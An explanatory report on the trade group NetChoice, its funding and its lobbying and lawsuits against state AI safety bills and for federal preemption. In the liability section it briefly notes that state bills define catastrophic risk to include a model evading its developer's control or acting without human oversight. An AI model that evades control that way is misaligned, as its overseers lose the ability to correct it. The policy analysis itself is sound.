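# NetChoice's campaign against state AI regulation

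## What NetChoice is, who funds it and who speaks for it

NetChoice is a Washington trade association of online businesses, including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. It is a non-profit, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, that companies fund to advance their shared interests. It spent its first two decades mostly on internet taxes, privacy and online speech, and it now also opposes state laws on artificial intelligence. It sends legislators letters and testimony against AI bills and lobbies for a federal law that would override state AI laws. It has also brought many First Amendment lawsuits against state internet laws, and it cites that record to warn states that are considering AI rules.

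The campaign matters because much of American AI law comes from the states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI even though President Trump had warned them not to in late 2025. Several of NetChoice's members build the systems these laws cover.

### How a state bill becomes law, and how federal law can override it

In most states a legislator introduces a bill, a committee holds a hearing on it, and both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures usually need a supermajority to override a veto, so vetoes are often final.

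An outside group can try to influence a bill at several points. It can testify before a committee, as NetChoice (2026) did in March 2026, when it told Connecticut legislators that the state's consumer protection and privacy statutes already address the risks of AI and that they should pass only the educational parts of a bill called SB 5. Once a bill has passed, the group can send the governor a letter asking for a veto. NetChoice's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists one to Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia about House Bill 2094. In New York, NetChoice and others lobbied the legislature without success against an AI safety bill and then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

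After a governor signs a bill, NetChoice can still challenge the law in court. A judge who thinks the challenge is likely to succeed can issue a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement of the law while the case continues. On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law that requires websites to show warning messages in the state's wording. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, described the suit as an attempt to stop the state from turning online services into its mouthpieces.

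This work proceeds one bill and one state at a time. Federal preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law or bars states from legislating on a subject, would be quicker because Congress can invoke it in a single statute. Preemption does require law, and in comments to the Federal Trade Commission of July 31, 2026, NetChoice (2026) argued that non-binding guidance from the agency could not preempt state law. It asked the commission to advise Congress on a national framework for AI.

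### Origins and members

NetChoice began work in March 2001 with the backing of online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce. Its 2024 tax return gives 2010 as its year of formation, presumably because the present legal entity dates from then. The history in NetChoice's *About Us* starts with interstate wine shipments, spyware bills and online real estate brokerage. NetChoice challenged a Maine law on minors' use of online services in court more than a decade before the social media cases that made it well known.

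As of January 2026, NetChoice had about three dozen members, but fewer separate companies, since Hotels.com, Orbitz, Travelocity and Vrbo all belong to Expedia, and Waymo and Wing belong to Google's parent, Alphabet. The members include small ones, such as the blogging site Dreamwidth, and some that few people would call internet companies, such as JPMorgan Chase.

NetChoice members OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google all train large AI models. The social network X, also a member, shares an owner with the developer of the Grok chatbot. Anthropic was not on the January 2026 roster, but NetChoice filed a brief urging a federal appeals court to accept Anthropic's appeal in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by book authors. NetChoice's support for a company therefore does not prove that the company pays it.

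The best-known departure is that of TikTok, which joined in 2019 and left in early May 2024, shortly after Congress passed a law to force its sale. Two people told Politico that the office of Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had pressed NetChoice to drop TikTok. NetChoice had been defending TikTok against state bans until just before the departure.

### What the tax returns show and what they hide

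Most tax-exempt organizations must file a Form 990, an annual return that anyone can read. ProPublica's *Netchoice* page gives the figures for 2017 to 2023, and the data site Siviq gives those for 2024, the latest year it lists. A group with NetChoice's fiscal year can delay filing its 2025 return until November 2026, and public copies appear later.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) |
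|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| 2022 | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| 2023 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| 2024 | 22.6 | 21.5 |

The jump in 2021 and 2022 came while NetChoice was fighting Florida and Texas over content moderation and Congress was considering the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the largest platforms. The totals don't show which fight brought in the money.

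The public cannot tell who gave NetChoice its money, because the group does not have to publish its contributors' names. Since 2020, the Internal Revenue Service has not required trade associations to report them even in confidence. Meta might supply a twentieth of the budget or half of it. On its 2024 return, NetChoice listed $19.4 million of its $22.2 million in contributions as "all other contributions," which the form separates from membership dues. If it filled in the form correctly, ordinary dues came to at most $2.8 million, and most of its income came from other payments.

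Much more is public about NetChoice's spending than about its funding. In 2024 it had 12 employees and spent $2.7 million on pay and benefits. It paid outside lobbying firms $6.4 million and outside lawyers $5.9 million, together 57% of its budget. The largest contractor, Plus Communications, received $3.8 million for lobbying. The law firm Lehotsky Keller received $2.9 million, Clement & Murphy $1.5 million and Davis Wright Tremaine $1.1 million. Steve DelBianco, the president, received $531,627 in pay and benefits. Chris Cox received $240,000 as a director, working an average of seven and a half hours a week. He is a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

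NetChoice also makes grants. On its tax return for 2024, it listed 30 that add up to about $2.36 million, but entered $0 for grants in the summary. Nearly all the recipients that work on policy favor light regulation. TechFreedom, a think tank, received $365,000, the Competitive Enterprise Institute $125,000, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, $30,000.

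The largest grant went to Patriot Voices, a group that former senator Rick Santorum founded with his wife, Karen. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* reported that NetChoice's $580,000 made up more than 75% of the roughly $740,000 that Patriot Voices raised in 2024. Patriot Voices was campaigning against the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would give minors and parents more control over social media. Issue One also found that NetChoice supplied all $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition raised in 2023. Issue One campaigns for the Kids Online Safety Act, but its figure for Patriot Voices matches NetChoice's own tax return.

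These grants concern child safety, and they are evidence about NetChoice's methods more than about its AI work. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* is more closely linked to AI. It lists groups that endorsed Senator Ted Cruz's proposals for light federal AI rules, including NetChoice, the Libertas Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. In 2024, NetChoice gave $35,000 to the Libertas Institute and $40,000 to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance. Both are free-market groups that might well have signed without a grant, but a senator who counts the three as separate voices should know that NetChoice had funded the other two. The question of whether NetChoice's supporters are independent has also come up in court. The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had given more than $800,000 to organizations that went on to file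 briefs supporting its lawsuits.

### Lobbying disclosures

NetChoice reports little lobbying in Washington, and its big members do most of their federal lobbying themselves. NetChoice spent $60,000 in the first quarter of 2026, down from $110,000 a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). It spent $60,000 again in the second quarter, while Meta spent nearly $6 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

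S-3, an outside firm, reported $60,000 in income from NetChoice for that second quarter. It may well be the same money, so adding the two sums could count it twice. S-3 named four lobbyists, all former government staff, including Matt Bravo, who used to run floor operations for Scalise. They lobbied the House and Senate on the antitrust bill, on named child safety and app store bills, and on "artificial intelligence," with no AI bill specified.

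The $6.4 million that NetChoice paid lobbying firms in 2024 is for a different year, but it probably differs from the federal figure mainly because tax returns cover more kinds of lobbying. Federal reports center on contacts with Congress and federal agencies, while the lobbying reported on a tax return can also include work in state capitols and appeals to the public.

State records add a little detail. The Virginia Public Access Project's *NetChoice* page shows that DelBianco and Amy Bos registered to lobby in Virginia in May 2025, with AI among their subjects. In Minnesota, NetChoice spent $68,750 in 2024 and $80,000 in 2025, according to the State Disclosure Platform's *NetChoice* entry. Wisconsin requires more detail than most states. Lobbying clients there name the bills they work on and can state a position. The State of Wisconsin's *NetChoice* record for 2025 lists the group as supporting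 four bills on local tax financing, two of them expressly for data centers, and none on AI rules.

Together, these records show that NetChoice lobbies on AI and give a partial idea of the cost. They seldom identify which AI bills it opposed or what changes it wanted. NetChoice's own letters and testimony are far better evidence of both.

### Who speaks for NetChoice

Older news stories about NetChoice tend to quote Carl Szabo, its former vice president and general counsel. NetChoice announced that his last day would be September 20, after nearly 14 years in which the group had grown from a staff of two. The announcement gives no year, but it was 2024, since the State of Wisconsin's *Carl Szabo* entry shows that NetChoice withdrew his authorization to lobby there on October 4, 2024. Szabo had testified in Congress on many subjects, including deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real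 people. In a line NetChoice has quoted, a February 2024 Bloomberg profile credited Szabo and colleagues with turning a "small, right-leaning lobby known for its brash tactics" into Silicon Valley's "litigation powerhouse."

Several colleagues have since been promoted. The current job titles below come from NetChoice's staff list as of August 2026, and the earlier ones from its 2024 tax return.

| Person | Post in 2024 | Post in August 2026 |
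|---|---|---|
| Steve DelBianco | President and CEO | President and CEO |
| Carl Szabo | Vice president and general counsel | Left in September 2024 |
| Bartlett Cleland | General counsel | General counsel and director of strategic initiatives |
| Amy Bos | Director of state and federal affairs | Vice president of government affairs |
| Zach Lilly | Deputy director of state and federal affairs | Director of government affairs |
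| Paul Taske | Litigation Center counsel | Director of the Litigation Center |
| Patrick Hedger | Not on the return | Director of policy |

Bos and Lilly work in government affairs, which deals with legislators and governors. NetChoice tells these officials that existing law already covers most of the harm from AI and that new duties would drive business out of the state. Hedger makes the case to federal agencies. When the White House science office asked which federal rules were holding AI back, Hedger (2025) responded with *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*. Taske runs the lawsuits, in which NetChoice argues that the First Amendment protects what online services choose to show and limits what a state can make them say. DelBianco has led the group throughout and, as the Virginia register shows, still lobbies on AI in person.

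NetChoice's testimony carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of its members, and members do sometimes disagree with it. NetChoice opposes the Kids Online Safety Act, but Snap and X have endorsed the bill, as Dataconomy reported, and so has OpenAI, according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. A NetChoice letter against an AI bill therefore does not establish that OpenAI or Amazon opposes that bill.

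The disclaimer also lets members help pay for opposition to a bill without putting their names to it. In testimony against a Tennessee bill on chatbots, NetChoice talked about a Knoxville accountant and a Murfreesboro contractor who might lose the AI tools they rely on. That could happen, but the bill's duties would fall on "large chatbot providers." NetChoice named five AI companies as suppliers of those tools, and three of them, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are NetChoice members.

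Members can stop paying NetChoice, but it is hard to judge from outside how much say they have over such positions. On its 2024 return, NetChoice reported that its board had four voting members, that the organization's members could not elect anyone to the board, and that no governance decisions needed their approval.

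## How NetChoice argues against state AI bills

NetChoice repeats four arguments in its letters and testimony on AI bills. It says the law should punish people who misuse AI instead of the companies that build it, that "reasonable" care is too vague a standard for developers to follow, that existing law already covers most harms, and that small firms would bear the cost. It usually adds that state AI laws form a patchwork and compel speech. How strong these arguments are depends a good deal on the bill, because NetChoice has used them against both bills that cover a few very large companies and bills that reach ordinary employers.

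### Frontier safety bills

Frontier safety bills cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and aim mainly to prevent catastrophes. California's legislature passed the first prominent one, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model and take reasonable care that it did not cause "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

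In August 2024, NetChoice and seven other groups, including TechFreedom, a recipient of NetChoice's grants, jointly asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill (NetChoice, 2024). The groups objected that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and they called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models could not acquire new skills on their own and so posed no existential threat.

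That last claim is less convincing now. A year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described AI agents that could write software and carry out cyberattacks with little or no human oversight. It also described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, with protocols for making them, within an hour. None of this is a mass casualty event, but a law meant to prevent one needs to be in place before the first occurs.

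Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His veto message does not mention NetChoice, and his reasons only partly match those in the letter. Newsom (2024) shared the worry about innovation, but his main objection was that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost. He argued that it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous and would burden large ones even when they were used for harmless work. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

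A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. Its main duties fall on developers that pass the same computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law sets no particular safety standard. Before passing it, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

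The committee's synopsis names five business groups that opposed SB 53 or wanted changes, and NetChoice is not among them. Two that opposed it outright, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, had signed the letter against SB 1047. On September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, NetChoice asked him to veto five other bills (Lilly, 2025, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request*). The omission of SB 53 from that request doesn't show that NetChoice supported the bill or was neutral on it, since a group can dislike a bill without asking for a veto. Meta, a NetChoice member, called the signed law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

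NetChoice opposed New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. In a letter published by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025), New York parents who supported the bill wrote that the version the legislature passed covered only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It would have required these companies to publish and follow safety protocols, test for extreme risks and tell the attorney general about critical incidents. The companies would also have had to fix any catastrophic flaw they found in a model before releasing it.

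In *New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) asked Governor Kathy Hochul on June 17, 2025 to veto the bill. He argued that it would add to the patchwork of state laws, put liability on the wrong party, rely on vague standards, stifle innovation and compel speech. Hochul signed an amended version that December. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, welcomed the result because it largely aligned the act with California's law and so reduced the patchwork. The changes may have partly met Hedger's objection about the patchwork, but several large AI developers and other lobbying groups were also pressing for a weaker bill, so the amendments are poor evidence of NetChoice's influence.

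### The Tennessee bill

Tennessee's SB 2171 and its House companion, HB 1898, resembled California's SB 53. According to the summary in Legilist's *HB 1898* (2026), a "large frontier developer" would have had to publish a safety plan on nearly the same topics as California's framework, and a "large chatbot provider" would have had to publish a plan for protecting children. Both would have had to report serious incidents to the state attorney general within 15 days.

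NetChoice opposed Tennessee's AI bill twice. *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898* (Bos, 2026) went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 23, and Bos signed further testimony to the Commerce and Labor Committee on April 6. Both times she urged Tennessee to learn from the veto of California's SB 1047, but she did not mention that Governor Newsom had since signed SB 53, which the Tennessee bill resembled much more closely. She also argued that requiring a company to describe how it "defines and assesses thresholds" for catastrophic risk was compelled speech. SB 53 requires the same description, and Meta had publicly welcomed that law.

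The day after the April testimony, the committee cut the Senate bill down to rules for large consumer chatbots and advanced it by 6 votes to 3, according to Citizen Portal's automated meeting summary, *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026). In the same summary, the bill's sponsor attributed the change to the White House, though the timing might suggest that NetChoice won it. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project, also told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the new text reflected its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*.

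On April 15 the Senate sent the bill back to the Commerce and Labor Committee. The House passed its version 94 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate never passed the bill, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists it as dead on April 24. The legislature did pass a bill that bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals, and it turned two other chatbot bills into requests for studies, according to *Research Plan* (2026) from TACIR, a state advisory commission.

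NetChoice got the outcome it wanted in Tennessee, but it is unclear whether it helped bring that about. The bill histories don't include a reason for the Senate's decision, and other groups were also campaigning against the bill. CCAGW, a group that campaigns against government waste, had urged House members to vote no, with no visible effect (CCAGW, 2026).

### Bills on hiring, companion chatbots and other uses

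NetChoice has also opposed bills about how people and companies use AI. It asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto Virginia's HB 2094, which covered high-risk AI, meaning AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. The bill would have required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.

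Two of the five bills in Lilly's California letter dealt with AI. SB 7 would have regulated employers' use of automated systems to make decisions about workers, and AB 1064 would have restricted companion chatbots for minors. Lilly called both "more of the same" after SB 1047, though neither was about catastrophic risk. He argued that AB 1064 defined harms so loosely that many companies would stop offering AI products to children, including educational ones. Newsom vetoed both bills in October 2025, writing that AB 1064's broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors' use of such tools. His reasoning was closer to NetChoice's than it had been on SB 1047, though he could have reached that view without NetChoice.

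Connecticut's SB 5 was much broader, combining whistleblower rules for frontier developers with limits on AI companions for minors, notices for job applicants and labels for synthetic content. After NetChoice testified against it in March 2026, the Senate reorganized and expanded it. NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Ned Lamont on May 6 to veto the bill, which by then also restricted personalized social media feeds for minors. As in March, NetChoice suggested passing the educational parts separately, including a state AI academy and workforce training.

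### Liability for misuse

To support the liability argument, Hedger wrote that the law does not hold a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company liable when a criminal uses its word processor to write a fraudulent letter. A developer cannot control everything people do with a general-purpose model, but most duties in the frontier bills more closely resemble carmakers' duties to meet safety standards and recall cars with dangerous defects, which apply whoever is driving. Under the Tennessee bill, a large frontier developer would have paid up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The violations were the developer's own failures, such as not publishing a safety plan or making false statements about it.

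The argument also does not cover accidents. In both SB 53 and the Tennessee bill, catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, or doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be murder or theft if a person did it. In such cases, there may be no one to punish for misusing the model.

The argument was stronger against SB 1047, which imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent harm. A developer might have been liable for a disaster that someone else caused on purpose. Bos made a subtler version of the argument in Tennessee, where only the attorney general could enforce the bill. She pointed out that parents suing a chatbot company for negligence could still use its published child safety plan as a "ready-made standard of care." She is probably right, but it is less obvious that this counts against the bill, since those parents would be holding the company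 to a plan it wrote itself.

### Vague standards

Hedger objected to phrases in the RAISE Act such as "unreasonable risk," "reasonably foreseeable" misuses and "reasonable protections." He argued that developers cannot foresee every misuse of a technology with almost unlimited applications. The parents who supported the bill replied that it imposed only a basic duty of care like those in other industries. Courts have long applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases, and the standard does not require anyone to foresee everything. Still, frontier developers have few past cases to guide them. The bill as passed could also have stopped them from releasing a model, so they would have had to guess in advance how the attorney general would judge it.

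The Tennessee letter weakens this objection. In it, Bos called the bill vague, but she also complained that it defined child safety risk in "explicit tort law language," with terms such as "intentionally or recklessly cause." Lawyers have argued over those terms for generations, so the terms are better understood than almost any new language a legislature could write about chatbots.

NetChoice's most concrete complaint about vagueness concerned the cost threshold in SB 1047, which depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute." NetChoice pointed out in its letter that large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts, so the average would be hard to work out. A developer that had spent about $100 million might not have known whether the law applied to it. SB 53 avoids the problem by using annual revenue, which companies already calculate.

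The March version of Connecticut's SB 5 barred AI companions for minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the companions were "capable of" certain behavior, such as offering mental health services. NetChoice answered that any chatbot able to discuss health might count, which is a fair reading, because a general-purpose chatbot is capable of nearly any kind of conversation. Its objection in May to the phrase "reasonable measures" was weaker, because that phrase is much more ordinary legal language.

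NetChoice objected both times to the definition of catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk," because the phrase sets no minimum probability. SB 53 and the Tennessee bill both use the phrase without setting one, but they limit the definition to listed kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure about 50 people or more, or cause over $1 billion in damage.

### Whether existing law is enough

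NetChoice made this argument most fully in Connecticut, where it relied on a February 2026 memorandum from the state's attorney general. The memorandum explains that the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act already forbids businesses to deceive consumers with AI, with civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Discrimination law applies whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision. The state's privacy law lets people opt out of some automated profiling and requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data.

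These protections are real, and they show that AI is subject to existing law. But the passages NetChoice quoted only describe which laws apply to AI, and NetChoice itself drew the conclusion that Connecticut needs no more of them.

NetChoice's case is weakest where SB 5 would have given people information. The bill would have required employers to tell job applicants about software used to reject candidates. An applicant who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to bring a discrimination claim, however strong the law is. It is also not obvious that the consumer, discrimination and privacy laws NetChoice cited could replace the bill's whistleblower rules for frontier developers, which would help staff report a danger before it harmed anyone.

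NetChoice replies that laws that overlap without quite matching confuse businesses, who have to work out which one governs and whether to follow both. That is a reasonable objection to careless drafting. Another objection is harder to reconcile with the claim of duplication. SB 5 provided that using an AI tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination claim, and NetChoice warned that employers would respond by abandoning software they had tested for bias. If discrimination law already treats human and automated decisions alike, as NetChoice also argued, the clause should change little. But NetChoice feared that plaintiffs' lawyers and the state's human rights commission would read it more broadly and refuse to count a careful audit as evidence of an employer's good intentions.

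### Small firms, and a startup in Nashville

In its April testimony on the Tennessee bill, NetChoice described a Nashville startup that builds AI tools for planning hospital discharges. The company employs about twelve people and has raised $3 million from early investors, but its product is not yet on sale. NetChoice said the bill would force the company to hire third-party auditors and write catastrophic risk assessments, which would add a year of compliance work. It said the company's rational response would be to move to Texas.

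The bill's definitions, as Legilist summarizes them, do not support this.

| Category in the bill | What a company needed to qualify | The startup |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Trains a frontier model | Builds tools for hospitals |
| Large frontier developer | $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | $3 million in funding, no product on the market yet |
| Large chatbot provider | $25 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | The same |
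| Large chatbot provider | A chatbot with 1 million monthly users that minors are likely to use | A tool for discharge planning |

The startup's $3 million is funding, not revenue, and even as revenue it would be only 12% of the lower threshold and 0.6% of the higher one. A rich parent company could lift the startup over a revenue threshold, but the startup would still need either a frontier model or a million monthly users to be covered. It therefore would not have had to write a safety plan or hire an auditor.

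NetChoice had reason to know this, because two weeks earlier Bos had written that the child safety duties applied "exclusively" to chatbot operators above a revenue and user threshold. She was making a different point, that the bill singled out AI companies and so fell outside the White House's exception for general child protection laws.

The claim about auditors is doubtful even for the companies the bill did cover. Their plans had to describe how they used third parties to assess risks, and before a release they had to publish how much outside evaluators were involved. One could read this as assuming that they would use outside evaluators, but it is much weaker than a rule requiring an audit, such as the one California's legislators removed from SB 53.

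Another of NetChoice's examples, a company with 40 employees that sells an AI tutor to schools, is less far-fetched, because children would use the product. To be covered, the company would still need a million monthly users and $25 million in revenue, or $625,000 per employee, and NetChoice gave neither its user count nor its revenue in the testimony. NetChoice also stressed that a tutor poses "no plausible catastrophic risk," but only frontier developers had to plan for catastrophes. Chatbot providers had to plan for risks to children, and their maximum penalty was $50,000 per violation.

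NetChoice's case in New York has the same problem. In the press release *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, Hedger called the bill a "legal minefield for New Yorkers trying to innovate," although the bill's supporters said it would apply only to the very largest developers. Small businesses could still suffer if those developers withdrew products from a state, as NetChoice warned in Tennessee, but NetChoice gave no example of a developer that had done so over a safety plan.

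The small-firm argument is more plausible against laws on the use of AI, because ordinary employers use it too. Lilly said SB 7 would cost California businesses between $524 million and $1 billion a year and predicted that all but the largest employers would delay adopting AI. The estimate comes from the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. It covers all businesses, so it does not show how much small firms would have paid.

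## The push for a federal law that overrides state AI laws

NetChoice's case for federal preemption starts with the differences among state AI laws. An AI product sold across state lines can fall under many of these laws, and the company selling it has to learn and meet the duties each one imposes. This is harder for a small firm than for Google. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, so NetChoice wants it to replace the state laws with one national rule.

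NetChoice's *Congress*, an appeal to lawmakers from late 2025, argues that a company operating nationwide effectively has to follow the strictest state's law. NetChoice calls the cost an "interstate innovation tax." With more than 40 other groups, it also signed Americans for Prosperity's joint letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which argued that a few states could end up setting the standard for the whole country. In that case, people in Tennessee would live under rules made by California legislators they cannot vote out.

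If companies follow the strictest state's rules, however, they face one demanding set of rules, not 50. Compliance becomes impossible only where obeying one state's law means breaking another's. In its July 2026 comments to the Federal Trade Commission, NetChoice (2026) argued that this could happen when attorneys general with opposite politics enforce subjective standards. That is plausible for rules about bias but much less so for safety plans and incident reports, since a company can usually write one plan that covers what several states require.

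### Testing the numbers

NetChoice cites more than 1,100 state AI bills introduced in 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group that wants preemption, counted 1,134 and found that 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies have to obey only those 131, about 12% of the bills. They include AI laws of every kind, so the total doesn't show how many bind AI developers. Laws that make frontier developers plan for catastrophes are much rarer. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) mentions two from 2025, California's and New York's.

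NetChoice's economic figures are weaker evidence than they look. It cites a US Chamber of Commerce warning that the country could lose 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. The Chamber got those numbers by extending Colorado's high-risk AI law nationwide. If every state had Colorado's law, there would be no patchwork, so the estimate measures the cost of strict rules. A federal law with the same content would presumably cost about as much. The figures also fit badly with a Common Sense Institute projection, also cited by NetChoice, that Colorado alone will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado has less than 2% of the US population but would account for about 6% of the lost jobs and 13% of the lost output.

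NetChoice also reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state laws and that a third of owners would cut back on AI or stop using it. These answers show that the worry is common, but not what owners have done where such laws are in force.

Opponents of preemption reply that states act because Congress has not. A bipartisan group from the California Legislature (2025) made this case to the House in May 2025, though the legislators agreed that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and supported targeted federal rules. Professor Neil Richards (2025) told a House subcommittee in written testimony that states had led internet regulation for three decades, with laws on privacy policies and data breaches, while Silicon Valley grew rich. He argued that these laws helped the industry by building public trust in it. The history shows that a large technology industry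 can grow under differing state laws, but it does not show that the laws caused the growth.

States can also copy one another's laws, and Richards pointed out that California's privacy law had become a national model. The Associated Press reports that Illinois legislators borrowed from the California and New York frontier laws but added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies. Copying therefore makes state laws more similar but still leaves differences, and NetChoice has some reason to expect those to grow because states considered more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

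### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium in its part of the federal budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, but it was still very broad. The California legislators pointed out that its definition of AI covered spell-check and robot vacuums as well as chatbots, and that it would wipe out state measures on deepfakes and children's use of AI companions.

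NetChoice applauded the proposal and urged Congress to follow it with AI legislation based on a House task force's report. NetChoice's *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation* argued that conflicting state laws would make it harder for small companies to outcompete large ones. NetChoice then wrote to the Senate in support of what it called a "temporary pause" to give the federal government time to develop a national approach. But the moratorium would have lasted until 2035 and included no federal rules to replace the state laws it blocked.

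That gap was also the basis of a constitutional objection. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws. Congress can regulate companies directly, and those rules then override conflicting state laws. The California legislators argued that the moratorium only ordered states not to pass laws, without regulating companies. Their objection is serious but might not have succeeded. In *Murphy*, the court also treated a federal law that stops states from regulating airline fares as valid, because it gives airlines a right to operate free of such rules. Defenders of the moratorium could have said that it gave AI companies a similar right.

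Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter and narrower version of the moratorium, then withdrew her support a day later, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The vote was a clear defeat for NetChoice, but the margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz and other senators who favored preemption also voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed.

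### A renewed pause and an executive order

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again promoting language to block enforcement of state AI laws. NetChoice again asked Congress for a temporary pause. This time it did not specify a length, and it added that states should still be able to protect consumers and children from abuses of AI tools. Those two exceptions could cover much of what states were doing, including children's chatbot rules that NetChoice opposes, so the effect of the pause would have depended heavily on how the exceptions were drafted.

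This attempt also failed. By March 2026, the White House and its allies had twice failed to attach preemption to unrelated legislation, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026).

On December 11, 2025, President Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it found problematic and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The White House said the order would not target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children. NetChoice applauded the order the same day and called the federal government "the appropriate regulator" of interstate commerce such as AI tools.

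An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. Six months later, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money under the order. In April, however, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado.

In a joint letter dated January 28, 2026, NetChoice and other groups asked Congress to temporarily bar certain state AI laws while it wrote a national framework. The order could not impose such a bar. Amy Bos signed for NetChoice. The other signers included CCIA and two groups that received NetChoice grants in 2024, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance.

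### The federal proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations to Congress. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalize developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. The second point is very close to NetChoice's argument about misuse. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers, control over where data centers go, and rules for their own use of AI. The framework also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

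Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the AI industry received the framework warmly. Patrick Hedger also praised it in NetChoice's *White House Releases AI Framework to Govern Tech for Americans Nationwide*, calling it "a positive step forward," but he objected to one part. The White House wanted age checks, such as parental confirmation, on AI services that minors are likely to use. Hedger warned that requiring identification would endanger privacy and block access to lawful speech.

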